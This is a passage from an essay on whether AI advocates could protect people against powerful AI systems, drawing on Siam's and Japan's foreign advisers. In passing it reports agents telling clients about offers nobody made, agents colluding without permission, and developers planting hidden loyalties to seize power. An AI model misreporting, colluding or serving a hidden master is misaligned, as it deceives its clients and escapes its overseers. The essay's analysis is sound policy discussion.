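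The games also fix in advance what each side wants, so they measure bargaining and leave out most of persuasion. Westengard persuaded the Presbyterian mission board to support putting its missionaries under Siamese courts, which many of the missionaries had feared. An AI advocate that could do the same would be useful in politics, but a game where the seller will accept 60 whatever the buyer says would not measure that skill.

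Finally, a test usually has one client with clear instructions. Members of a government or community may disagree about what they want, as the Japanese cabinet did in 1887, and an agent cannot obey both sides. Tests also score the outcome only for the parties to the deal. A game based on the Anglo-Siamese talks of 1909 would score the result for Britain and Siam but not for the Malay sultans, whose states passed from Siamese to British control.

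## Could people rely on AI advocates among AI systems?

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues what the people it serves want, could give house buyers cheap expertise in negotiation. It could also represent people in public debates and lawmaking that affect them but that they lack the capacity to deal with themselves. Laws would then follow people's actual interests more closely than when elected representatives have to guess at them. The paper does not recommend that AI entirely replace people in these decisions.

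People would need such help more if companies, courts and ministries handed much of their own work to AI systems. A citizen might then understand those systems no better than a Siamese minister understood European law in 1855. The hope that an AI advocate could protect that citizen depends on five premises:

1. **Loyalty.** The advocate serves its client, and nobody else with a stake in the matter.
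2. **Skill.** People can get advocates as capable as the AI systems they face.
3. **Judgment.** Clients can tell good advice from bad.
4. **Leverage.** The AI systems on the other side, or the people who run them, have a reason to heed the client's case.
5. **Dismissal.** Clients can always get rid of an advocate that serves them badly.

Meeting four of the five conditions may not be enough. In 1893 Siam had a loyal and learned adviser whom it could dismiss, but it had no leverage over France and lost the east bank of the Mekong.

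Nobody seems to have published a comparison between AI advocates and the foreign advisers of Siam and Japan. The closest published arguments compare AI agents with lawyers, political representatives or companies that run online marketplaces, and most of them deal with only one or two of these premises.

### Whom the advocate would serve

A loyal advocate could be either a delegate, who does what the client says, or a trustee, who does what is best for the client in the long run, even against the client's present wishes. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) borrows this distinction from the theory of political representation. Developers could make a delegate by training a model to imitate people's past choices, and a trustee by training it to maximise an estimate of their welfare.

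Suppose a tenant tells her advocate to get the lowest possible rent, and the landlord offers a discount for a three-year lease. The advocate knows from her messages that she will probably move next year. A delegate would sign the lease, and a trustee would refuse it. Either could be wrong, since she may have forgotten about the move or may be planning to sublet. Strobel acted as a trustee when he offered Britain three Malay states before telling the King, because he was sure Siam would be better off without them. An advocate would do better to use its own judgment, as a trustee does, but commit the client only to what she has approved. It would warn the tenant about the lease and wait for her answer.

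It is harder to find out who else controls the advocate. The law of agency assumes one principal and one agent, but *AI Agents are not ready* lists several parties that shape an AI agent's behaviour. One company trains the model, another may run it, a third builds an application around it, and others supply its tools and data. They influence the agent through hidden instructions, safety filters and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), none of which the user can inspect or change. *AI agent agency* concludes that such an agent cannot give a single user undivided loyalty.

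People may not need undivided loyalty from an AI advocate, however. Padoux owed his post to a treaty with France, yet he served Siam well on the penal code, where the two countries' interests hardly clashed. Similarly, a safety filter that stops an advocate from inventing evidence restricts the client but doesn't make the advocate disloyal to her. The danger arises when the people who control the advocate gain from its client's losses.

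Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect that danger to become normal unless governments and developers act. They distinguish a representative, who acts for one side, from a go-between, who deals with both. Platforms such as Amazon are go-betweens that take a cut and decide what buyers and sellers can do. If a platform also supplied people's agents, those agents could favour the platform's own products or those of sellers who buy advertisements. Users would notice this less and less because they would no longer compare offers themselves. Kapoor and colleagues want "agent advocates" that act only for their users and run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud.

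A developer could also hide whom an advocate serves. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn that a few people could secretly make AI systems loyal to themselves and use them to seize power. An advocate with a hidden loyalty might serve its clients well in thousands of ordinary disputes and fail them only when they opposed the developer.

On the other hand, testers can give an AI advocate the same dispute a thousand times, change only the name of the opposing company, and see whether the results differ. Nobody could test Strobel this way. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* describes similar tests, in which each agent works under a contract that lists its duties, spending limits and approved sellers. The tests cover 40 consumer situations and seven business ones. Seven fixed checks and one language model score the agent, including on whether a payment from a seller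 influenced its choice. But tests cover only what their designers thought of, and a developer who deliberately hid a loyalty would try to make it appear only in situations the tests don't cover.

In *Designing Loyalty*, an August 2026 brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Ella Genasci Smith, Victor Wu and Jennifer King proposed classifying the companies that train and offer agents as fiduciaries, whom the law obliges to put another person's interests first. The proposal partly answers the worry in *AI agent agency* that an AI agent cannot fear a lawsuit or the loss of its reputation, since both can deter a company. The brief asks that agents be free of "undisclosed" conflicts of interest, which seems to allow disclosed ones. But disclosure helps only a client who can go elsewhere, and Korean officials had to consult Stevens even though they knew all about his Japanese career.

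With tests and legal duties of this kind, people could probably trust an advocate in disputes where its developer has nothing to gain. They would have much less reason to trust it against the developer itself, the developer's business partners or a government the developer wants to please.

### Whether people could match the systems they face

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano set out the most general version of the hope for equal skill in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He imagined unaligned AI systems, which pursue their own goals, competing with people for influence over the distant future. The assumption is that whatever strategy such a system used, a similarly sized group of people could use an analogous one to gain about as much "flexible influence", meaning power and resources that people can later use for whatever they decide they want. If unaligned AI systems grew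 rich by building factories, for example, people could have aligned AI build factories for them.

The assumption rules out a lasting handicap, which would compound even if people started well ahead. Suppose, for illustration, that people start with 70 per cent of the world's wealth and unaligned AI systems with 30 per cent. If both fortunes grow tenfold, people keep their 70 per cent. If people's wealth grows only fivefold, because they slow their own AI down or forbid its most profitable tactics, their share falls to 54 per cent, and after a second such period to 37 per cent.

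Christiano offered the assumption as a premise for other arguments about AI safety and described ways it could fail. In the discussion under the post, he worried that people might not understand or care about the distant future, which would give AI systems that cared about it more at least a one-time advantage. He was particularly concerned that people might give their resources to an unaligned AI that "seemed like a good idea at the time". This could happen even after researchers had learned how to align AI, and he said it probably belonged in the post as well.

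In the same discussion Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI safety, raised a more basic problem. People make mistakes that an ideal strategist would not. An AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that has no user to obey, but an AI that overrides them takes control away from the user. Christiano replied that the user's instructions could be very broad, such as "Make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control". Wei Dai answered that Christiano had elsewhere described safe AI as carrying out much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. Christiano said that those descriptions applied to a step in training, and that the finished system would be more capable.

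Wei Dai was right that control has disadvantages. When Prince Charoon overrode his adviser in 1919, Siam had to wait six years for a French treaty. But it got better terms, and King Chulalongkorn also improved on Strobel's terms. Clients know things about their own interests that an adviser doesn't. In bargaining tests, too, agents got better results on average when a client answered their questions. Control would be a greater disadvantage where events moved too fast for anyone to ask the client.

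People also need access to a good advocate. In the tests, stronger models negotiated better prices, and large companies will usually be able to pay for stronger models than their customers can. Kapoor and colleagues think the public needs affordable computing power and capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A small firm could build an advocate on a big developer's closed model, but the developer might later change its terms. Kapoor and colleagues also want regulators to stop platforms from blocking users' agents.

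They also suggest that users could tell their agents to deal only with equally capable agents. This might work when one person sells another a bicycle, but people can't refuse to deal with the tax office just because it has a better model.

Giving both sides equally capable models would not make them equally strong. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they have to compete with autonomous AI agents. A company's lawyers would know what to ask the model, which documents to give it and when its answer looked wrong, but most of the company's customers would not.

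### Whether clients could judge the advice

A client cannot judge an advocate by the result alone. In Anthropic's market, employees rated their deals as equally fair whether the stronger or the weaker model represented them. The advocate's own account may also be unreliable, since some agents in other tests told their clients about offers that nobody had made.

But AI makes second opinions cheap. Siam had to employ lawyers from several countries before it could compare their advice. A tenant could get suggested changes to her lease from three different models in a few minutes.

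These opinions are less useful if the models make the same mistakes. Siam's lawyers had at least trained in different legal systems. Language models learn from much of the same text, and those in Żatuchin's analysis shared a preference for machine-written descriptions. If three models approve a clause, all three may have missed the same problem. The tenant might learn more by asking one model to argue against the lease as strongly as possible and another to respond, then deciding which made the stronger case.

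People may also lose the ability to judge if they rarely use it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that each time an institution bypasses people, its capacity for judgment weakens, until people keep their votes and formal authority but no longer have the expertise or social standing to contest what AI systems decide. An online essay, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, asks whether a society whose thinking had declined this far could recognise that AI systems no longer served it.

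This could happen, but relying on an adviser does not always lead to it. *Who's in Charge?* points out that deference is not harmful in itself. A patient can follow a doctor's advice for years and still notice when they need another doctor. A client needs to understand an advocate's work well enough to check it, as Komura could check Denison's. Most people could check an ordinary lease or job contract if the advocate explained the terms plainly. They would have far more trouble with a thousand-page law that one AI system had drafted for others to apply.

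### Why the other side would listen

An advocate may be loyal and skilled, and its client may supervise it well, but the client may still have nothing to bargain with. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how most of humanity could end up in this position:

1. Governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. They also need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
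2. As AI improves, competition pushes them to replace people with it. Those that refuse fall behind.
3. Once they need people less, they have less reason to serve them. People also lose the wages that gave them power as consumers.
4. Companies that profit from the change use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder to reverse.

Kulveit and colleagues give the historical example of the rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue and can ignore its citizens more than a state that taxes them. They add that even a dictator today needs police and soldiers who will obey orders, and that AI could remove this limit too. People as a whole could lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

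If this is right, people's position would resemble Siam's in 1893, when France needed nothing that Siam could withhold. Today workers can strike and customers can boycott a company, which gives their advocate leverage. The advocate would have much less if the company's workers and most of its customers were AI systems. It might still win the legal argument but fail to protect its client, as Denny did in Korea.

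Kulveit and colleagues nevertheless include "AI delegates" among their possible remedies. These would advocate faithfully for people and keep up with the competition that is replacing humans. The proposal fits the rest of their argument if people use such delegates early, while employers and governments still need people. They could then bargain for rights that would outlast their leverage, such as a share in the ownership of AI companies. Siam did something similar when it gained jurisdiction over British subjects by giving up land it might soon have lost.

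Rights of this kind would still need someone to enforce them. Korea had a written American promise of good offices, but it did not help. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that if people came to live on payments from the state, the state would gain power over them just as it stopped depending on their taxes.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that AI could concentrate power in a small number of owners, executives and officials, but finds little argument that these people would lose power too unless their AI systems were misaligned. If the reply is correct, an advocate would ultimately have to persuade human beings, which gives more reason for hope. In the 1920s Western governments gave up privileges they hardly used when Siam's negotiators made a good case. The owners of an enormously productive economy might likewise agree to give everyone a comfortable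 living, because it would cost them little. Giving everyone a share in decisions would be a larger sacrifice, however, and Kulveit and colleagues regard prosperity without influence as a form of disempowerment too.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticises the gradual scenarios, but for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people slowly lose their influence. That assumption is open to doubt, because mass unemployment could lead to strikes or bring to power governments that restrict AI while they still depend on human voters and workers. Such an interruption would give people time and more bargaining power, but they could not count on it happening.

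A client without leverage can also win if a court has power over the other side. Marion Cheek's estate could win against Siam because Siam had agreed to arbitration. Siam could not win that way against France, because France refused arbitration. AI advocates would therefore be most useful where the law already requires an organisation to respond, as in appeals over benefits or refunds. Many people now give up such claims because a lawyer would cost more than they could win.

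### Whether clients could dismiss an advocate

Kapoor and colleagues expect agents to learn so much about their users over the years that a new agent could not serve them nearly as well. That could make an agent hard to replace, as Denison's long memory made him, even though cancelling a subscription looks much easier than removing Stevens would have been for Korea. Kapoor and colleagues suggest applying data-portability rules to AI agents so that users can take their records to another provider. This would help, but the old agent's inferences from those records might not transfer.

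Other people could also take an advocate away from its client. A developer can replace the model behind it overnight, and Kapoor and colleagues concede that a company that starts by building loyal agents may later change its mind. Governments could also pressure the developer. The King of Korea lost George Foulk because China complained to Washington, and a citizen in dispute with a powerful state might lose an advocate in a similar way. An open-weight model gives better protection, since a user with enough computing power can keep running an old copy.

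A client who changes advocates may still be unable to do without one. Kulveit and colleagues think that AI systems could draft and interpret laws that people cannot follow without AI assistance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a useful test for when such dependence becomes dangerous. People can delegate decisions and keep control as long as they can still change the goals and the rules. They are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it, though they might still hold formal authority. By this test, the right to dismiss an advocate does little to protect the client unless they can turn to one from an unrelated developer, or to a human official with the power to hear the case.

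### Differences between human and AI advisers

At Portsmouth, Denison and Martens each read the treaty with a different government's interests in mind. Two AI advocates may be copies of the same model. If that model fails to detect that a phrase such as "status quo" could exempt houses from tax, neither side will notice. Each side could also practise against its own copy to learn when the other would give way, and the richer side could afford more practice. Law firms usually avoid acting for both sides in a dispute, but one developer's model could easily do so without either client knowing.

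Copies might also cooperate against their clients. Kapoor and colleagues admit that agents under users' control could still collude. OpenAI's agents worked together without permission in July 2026, although they were not bargaining for anyone. Kapoor and colleagues propose credentials that would identify each agent's model and a person or company responsible for the agent. A client could then see that the other side was using the same model and choose a different one.

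They also propose clearinghouses to watch agents' transactions for collusion and fraud. They do not think these would turn into new platforms, because each would do only one job. This may be too optimistic, since a body that every deal had to pass through could favour some parties over others even if it had only that job.

A popular AI model would also have far more clients than a foreign adviser did. Strobel's low opinion of the Malay states affected one government's treaty, while a flaw in the model could harm millions of people in the same week. But a developer who found the flaw could correct it for all of them, whereas Siam had to start again with each new adviser, who arrived knowing little about the country.

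The hardest difference to overcome is that Siam could train people to replace its advisers. Charoon and his colleagues could catch up because Western law changed slowly and a clever student could learn it in a few years. AI models may improve faster than anyone can study. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon take over. Siam had reason to train its own people because its advisers served on short contracts and then went home.

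But clients would not have to become as skilled as their advocates. Charoon still needed Eldon James to correct him, but he understood James's advice well enough to reject it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems in fields such as law and government to produce work that people can understand, which would help keep clients in Charoon's position. The requirement would also slow the advocates down, so a client whose opponents ignored it would be tempted to ignore it too. It would probably have to bind both sides.
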